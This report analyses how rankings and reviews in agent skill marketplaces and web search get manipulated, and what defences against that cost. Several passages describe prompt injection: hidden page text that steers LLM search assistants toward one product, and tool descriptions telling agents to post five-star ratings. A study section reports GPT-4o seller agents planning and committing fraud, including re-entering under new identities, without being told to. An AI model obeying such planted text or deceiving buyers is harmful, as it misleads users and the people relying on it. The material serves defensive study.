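Adding a language model to fixed rules was the most reliable improvement in Yang and colleagues' study. Cisco's scanner lets the model add findings but not remove any, so sensitivity rose from 36% to at least 88%, and the false positive rate rose from 12% to about 17%. SkillSpector's model can also dismiss findings. This cut false alarms with two of the three models, but it also dismissed some real attacks that the rules alone would have blocked. A registry that sends flags to human reviewers would probably prefer Cisco's approach, because reviewers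 can dismiss false alarms but will never see a threat that the model has dismissed.

Another practical combination is to run a lightweight scan on every listing and test only the suspicious ones. With this approach, Liu's team had to run only 4.4% of their skills. Pandey and colleagues object that such a scan misses skills that look harmless but have dangerous abilities. A marketplace could estimate how much its scan misses by also testing a small random sample of unflagged listings.

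*SkillScreen* (2026) describes a scanner that sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer and relies on other tools to catch harm hidden only in bundled code. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) combines file scanning, sandbox runs and an LLM agent in one detector. On review sites, the strongest evidence for combining methods is still JD.com's system, which lost more accuracy when it could not use account and device links than when it could not use similar reviews.

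That result and Mukherjee and colleagues' suggest that evidence about who did something is more useful than what they wrote. Erdélyi and colleagues found nearly the opposite for web spam. On WEBSPAM-UK2007, features taken from a few sample pages of each site, without link information, reached an AUC of 0.893, where 1 is a perfect score. Adding features that take more computation, including links and how they changed over time, raised the AUC only to about 0.90.

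Content features probably do well on a fixed collection because the spammers in it can't react. Their pages haven't changed since 2007, so a classifier can learn their habits. Once a search engine uses such a classifier, a spammer can rewrite his pages for almost nothing and test them again. Getting links from 100 independent sites still takes money or effort, even when he knows the search engine counts them. Content features are therefore good for catching today's careless spammers, but a marketplace should expect their accuracy to decay faster than that of link features.

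For agents, the cost of an account matters more than whether the evidence is text or behaviour. A wallet on Base costs almost nothing, so a graph of wallets is nearly as easy to rewrite as a description. A payment that an independent seller keeps is harder to fake. Passing unannounced retests on difficult work is harder still to fake, because the builder must either recognise the testers or do the work.

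New listings have no payments from independent customers and no history of retests, so a marketplace has to judge them mostly by their text and files. It could scan a new skill on arrival, test it in a sandbox before giving it a prominent place, and give more weight to evidence from real customers as it accumulates.

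## Costs, penalties and law

Detection deters a manipulator only if he expects to lose more from it than his manipulation earns. His sum is

$$\text{expected profit} = gT - C - pL,$$

where $g$ is the extra profit per day from a higher rank, $T$ is the number of days he keeps that rank, $C$ is the price of the fakes, $p$ is the chance that someone catches him, and $L$ is what he then loses besides the rank.

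### What the fakes cost

Fake ratings, installs and reviews are often the smallest part of the cost of gaming a ranking. Xiong and colleagues measured the median network fee for one ERC-8004 rating on each blockchain. The table compares those fees with payments researchers recorded on app-install platforms in 2019 and with payments to writers in the 2011 hotel-review experiment.

| Fake signal | Price of one | Price of 500 |
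|---|---|---|
| Rating on Base | $0.0027 | $1.35 |
| Rating on BSC | $0.0042 | $2.10 |
| Rating on Ethereum | $0.055 | $27.50 |
| App install | $0.06 | $30 |
| App install plus activity | $0.52 | $260 |
| Text of a hotel review | $1.00 | $500 |

The install prices are the amounts phone owners received, so developers paid more than these amounts. The one-dollar price for a hotel review covered only the text, not an account to post it from.

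According to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, sellers who buy reviews on Amazon and similar sites usually pay in free products or commissions. Language models have since made writing the reviews almost free, but the other costs apparently remain. In September 2026 Singapore's consumer regulator accused one provider of selling fake reviews to about 100 businesses. *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he allegedly used both AI-written reviews and people recruited on Telegram. If so, he was probably paying those people mainly for the use of their accounts.

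On Base, the average agent with traceable income had received $16.74 in a little over three months. Suppose one fake rating would add 10% to that, or $1.67. The rating costs a quarter of a cent, so if the registry caught one manipulator in ten, each one caught would have to lose at least $16.70 to make faking unprofitable on average. That is roughly everything the agent had earned, and the penalty would have to rise in proportion for agents that earn more. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend that influence over a score should cost more as more money depends on it. For example, reviewers could stake money and forfeit it if someone successfully disputes their rating. ERC-8004 currently imposes no financial penalty for posting a fake rating.

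### Why bans fail when names are free

The usual penalty is a ban, but a banned builder can open another account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this affects a community of strangers. Players meet at random, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. Everyone can see the record attached to a name.

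If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, so cheating brings no net gain. If players can get new names for free, one can cheat, collect 2 points and return in the next round as a newcomer. The players could threaten to all cheat forever once anyone cheats, but then a single malicious player or accidental keystroke would end all cooperation.

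A sturdier arrangement lets established players cheat newcomers at first, which gives everyone a reason to keep a good name. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If a tenth of the players leave each round, cheating newcomers uses up about 5% of the total benefit, and most of that loss falls on newcomers who did nothing wrong. In practice, new sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices, and newcomers who traded playing cards online had to send their card first and hope the other trader followed through.

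On ClawHub, a new skill's search score is half a point below the median listing's, which makes an honest builder's work hard to find. A manipulator can close the gap with 515 fake downloads, which would cost about $31 at the 2019 app-store price. Making newcomers build reputation slowly therefore only works if reputation is hard to fake, because otherwise it holds back honest builders and barely delays manipulators.

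**Entry fees** let a community trust newcomers immediately, but a fee high enough to stop rich players from cheating can shut out poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times more to poor players than to rich ones, and the average player stays for ten rounds. A rich player gains 1 point by cheating and starting again. A fee that outweighs this gain would be worth at least 100 points to a poor player, who can expect only about 10 points in total and so won't pay it.

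**Deposits** are gentler because honest builders get their money back. Suppose a marketplace asks for $100, the builder could have earned 5% a year on it, and there is a 1% chance each year that the marketplace confiscates it by mistake. The deposit costs an honest builder about $6 a year, while a manipulator with a 50% chance of losing it would lose $50 on average. However, someone has to decide who forfeits, which is why Friedman and Resnick preferred fees. An ordinary marketplace has an operator who can decide, but an on-chain registry doesn't. A deposit still excludes a builder who doesn't have $100 to spare, so a marketplace might ask for it only when a listing is about to become prominent.

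**Identity checks** can limit each person to one name. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which let a person prove that he has only one name in a community without revealing who he is. They explain the cryptography with an envelope analogy. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. The applicant can then show a certified name that the intermediary has never seen.

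Giving each person one name for life would stop a builder from posing as 300 customers, and it would let a marketplace treat a company's 200 agents as having one owner. But somebody would still have to verify the real person behind each signature, and people can rent out their names, as paid app promoters do with their accounts. Errors would also be more serious, because a builder banned by a faulty detector would lose the marketplace for good unless he could appeal. If new names were free, he would lose only his downloads and reviews.

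### Where enforcement hurts

Enforcement can also target whatever manipulators need to earn money. The best evidence comes from the spam trade. Around 2010, researchers bought goods advertised in spam email and traced the domain names, web servers, banks and suppliers behind each sale. They judged each target by how hard it would be to replace. A new domain cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a thousand hacked computers cost between $5 and $200. A merchant account, which lets a seller take card payments, took days or weeks to arrange directly with a bank. Middlemen needed at least five days and held back some of the money in case of trouble.

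Thirteen banks handled the 76 purchases for which the researchers had transaction details. Weighted by spam volume, three banks took the payments for more than 95% of the goods. That figure assumes that all of a seller's sites used the same bank, but the researchers found only two exceptions among their orders. During another four months of ordering, many sellers stayed with their bank, most of the others moved to another of the original 13, and only one new bank appeared.

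*Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, also examined cutting off payments, since a spam campaign that can't collect money isn't worth running. In the process McCoy (2016) describes, an investigator orders something from a counterfeit shop, identifies the merchant account that took the money, and complains to Visa or MasterCard. According to the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security, accounts that had been in use for some time generally became inactive within a month of a complaint. Crooked payment processors responded by trying to recognise and block test purchases, much as a cloaked website recognises a crawler.

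Measures that don't target payments have worked less well. For *Search + Seizure* (2014), Wang, Der and colleagues spent eight months crawling Google's results for 16 kinds of branded goods. They found 2.8 million results that led to 7,484 stores selling counterfeits, and traced more than half of the results to 52 campaigns. To estimate sales, they placed test orders and noted how much each store's order numbers had risen between tests. The estimate is an upper limit, because not every order number is a completed sale.

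Demotion seemed to cut orders when it pushed pages far enough down the results. One campaign's results fell sharply in December 2013, its orders slowed soon afterwards, and its stores later stopped processing orders. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had stopped promoting them. For most of March 2014, another campaign had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady.

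Google also marked some results as hacked, since many of the pages that led to the stores were on hacked websites. The label appeared on only 2.5% of the results and took an average of 13 to 32 days to appear. Google put it only on a site's home page, and labelling the inner pages as well would have covered about 50% more results.

Brand owners seized almost 40,000 domain names through the courts over two years. These included only 290 of the 7,484 stores, or 3.9%, and those stores had typically been visible for seven to ten weeks before they were seized. The campaigns redirected customers from 187 of the 290 to new stores, on average within 7 to 15 days, and one campaign did so within 24 hours. In terms of the sum above, a seizure ended $T$ after the store had made most of its profit, and $L$ was the price of a new domain, a few dollars. The seizure could cost the brand owner 50 to 100 times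 as much.

A marketplace that collects customers' money is in the same position as the banks but has better information. It could, for example, hold each payment for 30 days before passing it on. If manipulation earns a builder $20 a day and the marketplace catches him after 60 days, he keeps $600 instead of $1,200. If it catches him within 30 days, he keeps nothing. Honest builders have to wait for their money too, which is hardest on new ones, but the marketplace could shorten the delay as a builder establishes a good record.

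Many agent marketplaces don't have this option. ClawHub and skills.sh list free skills, and whoever publishes a skill that steals passwords makes money outside the marketplace. Payments through x402 go straight from the buyer's wallet to the seller's, and a new wallet costs nothing. A facilitator could refuse to record a known wash trader's payments, but the trader could probably switch facilitators more easily than a spammer could find a new bank.

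### Penalties that rivals can trigger

If a marketplace bans every listing that has fake positive ratings, a builder can get a competitor banned by buying fake ratings for its listing. On Base, 500 fake ratings cost $1.35. Google eased the same concern in web search when it began discounting bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to.

Hostile ratings are just as cheap, since the formula for raising an average also applies to lowering one. Under ERC-8004, a client can withdraw its own rating, but the rated agent can only reply. If reviewers forfeit a stake whenever someone wins a dispute against them, some people will dispute honest ratings, so complainants should also have to risk a stake. If that stake is too high, though, a customer who has lost five cents won't complain.

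Even without sabotage, a penalty can fall on the wrong person, such as an app developer whose contractor bought installs. Brand owners mostly left alone the hacked websites used in the counterfeit trade, because they could have been liable for seizing an innocent owner's domain.

This is why platforms often discount a suspicious signal instead of punishing the listing. Ignoring 500 fake ratings removes their benefit whoever bought them, and an honest builder flagged by mistake loses a few real ratings rather than his business. However, discounting sets $L$ to zero. In the example from Base, a manipulator who would gain $1.67 from a rating that costs a quarter of a cent should keep trying as long as more than one attempt in about 600 gets through. He has reason to stop only if the detector is nearly perfect or fakes become much more expensive.

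A marketplace can therefore separate what anyone could have done from what only the builder could have done. Strangers can buy stars, downloads and ratings for a listing, so the marketplace should discount these unless payments or messages link them to the builder. Nobody else can write his description or hide a script in his files, so punishing him for those is much safer. Public warnings fall between discounting and punishment. Osborne wants Canadian regulators to require platforms to use them, along with bans and lower search positions. But if a rival has sabotaged a listing, a warning label would add to the harm the rival intended.

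### What the law covers

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans six practices and allows penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The banned practices are reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, payment for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, undisclosed reviews by insiders, company-run review sites that pose as independent, the suppression of bad reviews, and trade in fake signs of social media influence. If a court treated each of 100 fake reviews as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $5.3 million. A one-in-10,000 chance of that penalty is an expected loss of about $530, which is more than the cost of 500 fakes of any kind in the table above. For an anonymous wallet owner abroad, the chance is probably much smaller.

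Recent American cases have combined claims about reviews with other complaints. In October 2026 a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of defrauding victims of sexual blackmail with false promises of help and deceptive reviews, Newsroom America reports. In November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that included suppressing negative reviews, according to Newsroom America. That total doesn't show what the review practices alone would have cost.

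Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines under the act without going to court. Cochrane (2026), the CMA's head of consumer protection, writes in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the agency has opened 20 investigations in all. Since April 2026 it has settled seven cases, imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered redress of more than £2.3 million. These figures cover consumer law generally, including a case about cancelled heating oil contracts. In 2025, after investigations that began under the older law, Google and Amazon promised the CMA stronger action against businesses that buy reviews, and Google agreed to put warnings on those businesses' profiles. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition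 Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding.

EU consumer law has banned false reviews since 2022. A site that presents reviews as coming from real customers must take reasonable steps to check that they do, and online marketplaces must tell consumers the main factors that determine the ranking of search results. A separate 2019 regulation gives businesses that sell through platforms a similar right to an explanation. It exempts details that would help someone manipulate the results, so a marketplace could disclose that downloads affect ranking without saying how much. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing that regulation.

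None of these laws was written with agents' feedback in mind. The CMA (2026) stated in November that the same consumer rules apply to AI agents as to any other product. That statement concerns what companies tell the people who use their agents, and it doesn't settle whether a rating from an agent is a consumer review.

A builder who has his own agents post praise as if they were customers is clearly posting fake reviews, whatever software wrote them, and the American rule covers AI-written reviews. An agent that has used a tool and rates it honestly for its owner is harder to classify. The British act defines a fake review as one that falsely claims to reflect a person's genuine experience, and a rating openly labelled as an agent's might not make that claim. A tool description that tells visiting agents to leave five stars is harder still to classify, because the builder pays nobody and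 the agents really did use the tool.

Fake downloads and payments aren't reviews, so bans on fake reviews may not cover them. GitHub stars look enough like social media "likes" that the American ban on fake social media influence might cover them, but download counts are a weaker fit. A builder who advertises an inflated count could still be liable under general rules against deception. British and EU consumer law may not protect a company whose agent picked a tool because of fake ratings. The company would then have to sue for misrepresentation, if it can find out who owns the listing.

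## Why each defence drew a new form of manipulation

A manipulator who fears a penalty can stop, or switch to a kind of faking that the platform doesn't yet punish. Many manipulators of web search, app stores and review sites have switched. The table gives a few examples, and the sections on links, downloads and reviews explain the defences.

| Where | Defence | Response | Next defence |
|---|---|---|---|
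| Web | Google counts links as votes, from 1998 | Link farms, then bought links | Penguin demotes sites with bought links, 2012 |
| Web | Penguin, 2012 | Expired domains, and pages placed on trusted sites | Google bans both, 2024 |
| App stores | Google's charts count use as well as installs, by 2019 | Developers pay people to use the app | Researchers tell paid promoters from ordinary users by data from their phones, 2021 |
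| Reviews | Amazon checks that reviewers bought the product | Sellers refund real buyers, documented in 2022 | Amazon promises Britain's consumer regulator stronger action, 2025 |

Each defence made one way of faking a signal more expensive, but the signal still affected who got customers, so manipulators moved to the next cheapest way of faking it. Limits on the length of app titles have lasted better because developers cannot pay to exceed 30 characters.

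### The spam filter game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied this cycle as a game between a spam filter and a spammer who knows how the filter works. The filter scored each word by how much more common it was in spam than in honest mail, and blocked a message if the total was too high. The test data were 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer lost 1 point for each word he added and gained 20 for each message that got through, so he would add at most 20 words to a message. In another version, he could only swap words for synonyms.

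| Filter and spammer | Spam missed, of 481 | Honest mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, spam unchanged | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer swaps synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates synonyms | 164 | 1 |

When a message looks honest, the improved filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into that message, and counts their likelihood as evidence of spam. The filter has an unrealistic advantage because it is given the exact cost to the spammer of each change.

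Dalvi and colleagues then let the spammer and the filter take turns responding to each other in the version with added words, and the two never settled into stable strategies. If the word "syntax" appears mostly in honest mail, for example, the spammer adds it, the filter learns that spam contains it, and the spammer switches to other words. The filter then relearns from mail in which spammers have stopped using "syntax", so it treats the word as a sign of honest mail again, and the spammer goes back to it. The filter's results swung between the same two levels. A registry that retrains its scanner only on recent listings could fall into the same loop, so it should keep testing for old tricks after builders stop using them.

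### Raising the bar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a similar game between a jury and a contestant. The jury publishes its rule, and the contestant then decides whether it is worth changing what the jury sees. In the paper's example, a school favours applicants with many books at home because the number of books predicts success at school, but parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

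Suppose a marketplace features every listing that scores 10 or more, faking each point costs 1, and a featured place is worth 3. Builders whose listings truly score 7, 8 or 9 will fake their way to 10, if we count those who only break even. The marketplace can anticipate this and raise the bar to 13, which builders can reach without a loss only if their listings truly score at least 10. But a builder whose listing truly scores 10 then has to fake 3 points to be featured. The table has one listing at each whole score from 5 to 15, and counts a listing as deserving a place if its true score is 10 or more.

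| Bar | Undeserving listings featured | Spent on faking by undeserving listings | Spent on faking by deserving listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Builders spend 6 on faking wherever the bar is set. Raising it makes the selection more accurate, but shifts the spending from builders who don't deserve a place to those who do.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proved that this trade-off is general. For a broad class of cost functions, any rule that is more accurate against gaming than the ordinary cut-off also makes it harder for deserving people to pass. Using American credit scores, they showed that the burden can be greatest for disadvantaged groups, and that the gap between groups grows as the rule gets more accurate. They suggest setting the bar between the two extremes,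 which are 10 and 13 in the example.

The marketplace can also make faking more expensive. If faking a point costs 4, a seller whose listing is at 9 would pay 4 to gain 3, so the bar can stay at 10 and nobody fakes. Commissions, deposits and identity checks work this way. The marketplace can also give less weight to signals that are easy to fake, such as likes, but it then loses whatever honest information they carried.

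Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue spammers would lose by making each change, such as removing a link to malware, and trained a classifier that expected them to make only the changes they could afford. It beat a standard classifier even when the estimates were quite inaccurate and the spammers gamed the system only a little.

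### When every publisher manipulates

Builders also have to consider what their rivals will do. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put up web pages for fictional cameras and hid text in some of them telling the model to recommend the camera on that page. When they asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot for advice, it was 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera with hidden text as a comparable rival.

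They then tested four competing listings on both Bing and the search engine Perplexity, varying how many used the attack. A listing without the attack could get more recommendations by adding it, no matter how many rivals already used it. But when the attack spread, all the listings did worse than if none had used it. Claude 3 Opus, the model used in the Perplexity test, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

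This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had cheated. The models date from 2024. A rival who holds back doesn't always lose. In the advertising experiment, when most of the servers that tell the time made boastful claims, three models chose one that made plain claims every time.

Sellers who compete repeatedly might each refrain from manipulating rankings as long as the others do. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, worked out when this cooperation can last and found that a partial defence can make it less stable.

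A simplified version shows why. Two sellers share 100 customers equally, and an attack costs as much as 5 customers are worth. An attack succeeds with probability $p$. If only one succeeds, that seller gets all 100 customers. If both succeed, the search results become so bad that 80 customers leave and the sellers split the rest. Once a seller attacks, both attack every month from then on. The truce holds only if the sellers value next month's profit, relative to this month's, by a factor of at least

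$$\delta = \frac{50p - 5}{50p + 40p^2}.$$

The top line is what a seller gains by breaking the truce for a month. The bottom line adds what he then loses in every later month.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Lowest value of next month's profit at which the truce holds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0 |

Two sellers who value next month's profit at 55% of this month's would keep the truce if attacks always succeeded, because a war would drive most customers away. If the search engine blocks half of all attacks, both sellers' attacks succeed together only a quarter of the time, so a war would do less damage and the truce breaks. A defence that cuts the success rate to 20% restores it. Hu also found cases in which limiting how well attacks can work does nothing, because the most tempting kind of attack is still available.

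In the model, each seller can see whether the other attacked. Hu acknowledges that real sellers mostly see rankings, which makes a truce harder to keep. It would be even harder in a registry with 65,000 listings and free accounts, so the paradox matters most in small niches where a few established sellers know one another.

### Copying the winner

Publishers who don't know the ranking rule can still see which documents rank first. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues had students compete over several rounds to get their documents ranked highest for a query. After each round the students saw the ranking but not the rule, and a common strategy was to copy features of the previous winner. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) explains that this is also an equilibrium in theory, because copying past winners limits how much a publisher could regret their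 choice when nobody knows what the ranker rewards.

*LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which language models take the place of the students. It compares groups of four copies of Llama 3.1, a small open model, with groups of four students from an earlier contest. Each copy had a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The models competed for 30 rounds and the students for seven.

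| | Students | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents among the four after seven rounds | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.75 |
| Quality of winning documents, out of 3 | 2.05 to 2.15 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Best player's wins, compared with an equal share | 2.62 times | 1.4 times |

The models' documents resembled one another more than the students' did, and Mordo and colleagues conclude that models reduce diversity more than people do. But after seven rounds, the difference in outright copying was small. The number of different documents kept falling in the models' longer contests, but nobody knows whether the same would have happened with the students over 30 rounds. The models were also copies of one another, so some similarity was inevitable. In a contest among five copies of another small model, Gemma 2, only about half of the documents were still different by the end. Telling Llama not to copy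 helped somewhat.

The models' winning documents were better written but slightly less relevant to the query, so no single document was clearly worse for users, but users lost variety. If listings in a skill registry converged like this, a score like ClawHub's would also give nearly identical descriptions nearly identical text scores. Downloads would then decide the order, and builders would have more reason to fake them.

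Strict ranking may itself encourage manipulation. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat, 2017) proved that putting the most relevant document first isn't always best for users once authors respond to the ranking. In some cases, adding randomness to the order serves users better.

### Secret rules

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret isn't a robust way to stop gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from the results. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* gives efficient methods for learning enough about an unknown spam filter to get past it, at least when the filter simply adds up weighted features.

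Secrecy can also backfire. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra mistakes a decision-maker makes because applicants have to guess the rule. In the example above, suppose the marketplace sets the bar at 13, expecting deserving builders to fake their way up to it, but keeps the number secret. Builders guess 12, one point too low. The deserving builders at 10 and 11 fake up to 12, the deserving builder at 12 doesn't fake, and all three are rejected.

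If the marketplace had kept a secret bar of 10 and builders had guessed 9, everyone who faked would have failed and every deserving listing would have passed, until builders learned the real bar. In this example, secrecy helps when deserving builders can pass without doing anything, and hurts when the marketplace has raised the bar because it expects them to fake. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced mistakes.

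Their experiments with loan applications also showed that secrecy can do more harm to people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. On a marketplace, the people harmed most would probably be new builders, while an agency with 100 listings could work out the rule from its own results.

A marketplace can therefore publish what it rewards and keep private how it detects fakes. An honest builder needs to know that clear descriptions and satisfied customers raise his rank, but not how many accounts have to act together before a lockstep detector flags them.

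### Delayed penalties

An instant penalty shows a manipulator what triggered it. Suppose a builder knows eight tricks and the marketplace can detect three of them. If the marketplace reacts within minutes, he can try all eight on one listing in an afternoon and keep the five that work. If it announces penalties once a month, testing them one at a time takes eight months. But he can also open eight accounts, try one trick on each, and learn which ones work after a month. Delay therefore protects a marketplace only if extra accounts are expensive or difficult to open.

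Delaying action against a manipulator gives him more time to profit, unless the marketplace is still holding his payments. Delay is a bad idea for skills that steal passwords, since every extra day brings more victims.

Google has tried both approaches with Penguin. Before 2016, Google ran it only occasionally, which presumably made it hard for link sellers to tell which links had caused a demotion, but also made reformed sites wait to recover. Penguin now discounts bad links, and buyers learn less from this than from a ban because an ignored link looks much like one that was never worth much.

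A registry could do the same with downloads by leaving suspicious ones out of the ranking but still showing them in the public count. A builder who watched his rank closely would eventually notice that these downloads weren't raising it, and the public count would mislead anyone who trusted it.

### Whether search has got worse

Google and spammers have been adapting to each other for more than 25 years, so Google's results should show whether its defences are keeping up. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results contained affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission on sales, although only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Pages with more affiliate links tended to have simpler text. Google's updates noticeably reduced affiliate spam, but the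 effect mostly didn't last.

This is decent evidence that search engines struggle with a type of page that earns its publisher money, but weaker evidence that search as a whole is getting worse. An affiliate link isn't proof of spam, the researchers chose an especially commercial kind of query, and one year is too short to show a long-term decline.

Newer evidence from other platforms is also mixed. New language models barely changed the ratings in Trustpilot's unverified reviews. Fake stars stayed a tiny share of all GitHub stars, but in one month a sixth of the fast-growing repositories had a fake star campaign. A platform-wide average can therefore look healthy even when manipulation is common among the listings competing for attention.

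The clearest improvement may be the fall in x402 payments after the largest facilitator introduced its fee. If the fee caused the fall, it did so by making each fake payment more expensive, without anyone having to identify the fakes.

### Agents that learn to rank higher

In most of these histories, people tried something, waited and tried again. An agent can do this far faster. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to win ranking contests. For each of several hundred queries, a model wrote several versions of a document and a ranker ordered them. Training then made the model more likely to write the top version and less likely to write the bottom one. In a second approach, several copies of the model competed over repeated rounds, so the training data included responses to rivals.

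The model received only the ranker's ordering, not its scores or inner workings. The trained models consistently beat models given only written instructions, and they also did well with rankers they hadn't trained on.

In the ClawHub experiment, by contrast, text tuned on one embedding model's scores ranked no better than chance on another. The results may differ because that attack added a short string of words suited to one model, while these agents rewrote whole documents and may have learned ways of writing that many rankers score highly. The agents' task was also easier, because all the competing documents started out identical, whereas a new skill has to overtake listings with thousands of downloads. A builder could still practise against a free copy of a ranker and then use what the agent learned on a real marketplace.

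If an agent makes trial and error cheaper, so that each fake point in the example with the bar costs 0.25 instead of 1, builders can afford 12 fake points instead of 3. The marketplace would then have to raise the bar from 13 to 22 to keep out every listing with a true score below 10, and even a listing with a true score of 15 would have to fake seven points to pass.

### Buyers with the same weakness

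A million shopping agents running on the same model are likely to fall for the same trick, whereas human shoppers may differ in what fools them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what happens when a platform and its sellers both learn to exploit such a shared mistake. Vertical tacit collusion means that the two sides end up working together against buyers without ever communicating.

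The simulation has six sellers, a platform and one AI buyer. The platform decides how much sellers' bids affect the ranking, and the sellers decide how much to bid and how aggressively to optimise their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The buyer is a formula based on earlier measurements of models' biases, not an actual language model. The table shows how the buyer's benefit, measured as quality minus price, changed compared with a fair market.

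| Who learned | Change in the buyer's benefit |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers did no harm on their own because the platform still ranked by quality. Better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions, so better products had more persuasive descriptions. In a separate test, letting bids count for up to two thirds of the ranking did no harm, but ranking entirely by bids caused severe losses.

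That result offers a skill registry limited reassurance, because the simulated platform knew each product's true quality, whereas a real registry has only downloads, reviews and scores, which sellers can fake. The findings also depend heavily on the assumptions about the buyer. Being first in the list added 1.30 to a product's appeal, while all the differences in quality and price together accounted for about 0.15. When Affonso removed the buyer's biases, the extra harm from both sides learning at once fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

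Real agents do favour certain positions, as the first-offer bias in *Magentic Marketplace* showed, but which positions they favour varies between companies' models. A marketplace can also randomise the order of similar listings, which would remove most of what the simulated platform was selling.

### Deception nobody requested

Selling agents may also cheat without their owners telling them to. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which GPT-4o plays the buyers and the sellers. A seller knows the quality of its products, but buyers see only what it advertises and its past ratings, which appear after a delay. The platform sets the prices. An honest sale earns the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one, while passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6.

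Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. All of them planned to cheat towards the end, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and 63.4% planned to return under a new identity after damaging their reputation. In 43.4% of answers, sellers planned to exploit the early rounds before ratings appeared. They cheated less than they had planned, and about 46 of 357 sales in an average run (13%) were counterfeit.

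Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but the game rewarded profit and made cheating the most profitable choice. Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times, with one model that is now old, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The sellers' behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. In later tests where sellers could message one another, counterfeits fell to 7 to 10 a run, even though the researchers had put the sellers under financial pressure.

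The researchers also tried a warrant, a deposit that a seller can attach to a claim. If a buyer pays $1 to challenge the claim and it proves false, the seller forfeits $8, which turns the $6 earned by cheating into a $2 loss. If a fraction $q$ of buyers challenge, cheating earns $6 - 8q$ on average, so honesty pays better once more than a quarter of them do. Counterfeits fell from 45.8 to 14.0 a run, while total sales rose from 357 to about 462. In the simulated price war, warrants barely reduced cheating.

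A warrant needs a claim that somebody can check, so it would suit a stated file limit better than a promise of good legal advice.

### Automation on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same tools. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a filter for blog spam that detects when its performance may be slipping and retrains itself without human help. BenchJack, which finds ways to cheat on agent tests, can also help repair those tests. A registry could train agents like Mordo and Dekel's against its own search function before releasing it, and fix whatever weaknesses they find. Checking all of ClawHub with a cheap model costs about $75, so a registry can afford to rescan every listing whenever someone discovers a new trick.

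A marketplace can also see every account's activity, while a manipulator sees only his own results. It can keep some of its evidence private and test new detectors on years of old records. These advantages are largest when manipulation requires many accounts, because an agent that writes a thousand reviews in a minute still needs a thousand accounts to post them. When manipulation requires only text, automation helps the manipulator at least as much as the marketplace, since he can run the same scanner and rewrite his text until it passes.

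Automation doesn't remove the harm of accusing honest people. Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter missed 93 spam messages when blocking an honest message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam one. When it counted as 1,000 times as bad, the filter missed 164, even though it still anticipated every word the spammer would add. An agent marketplace can scan 65,000 listings overnight, but if it wrongly removes 3,000 of them, somebody has to deal with the builders' complaints.
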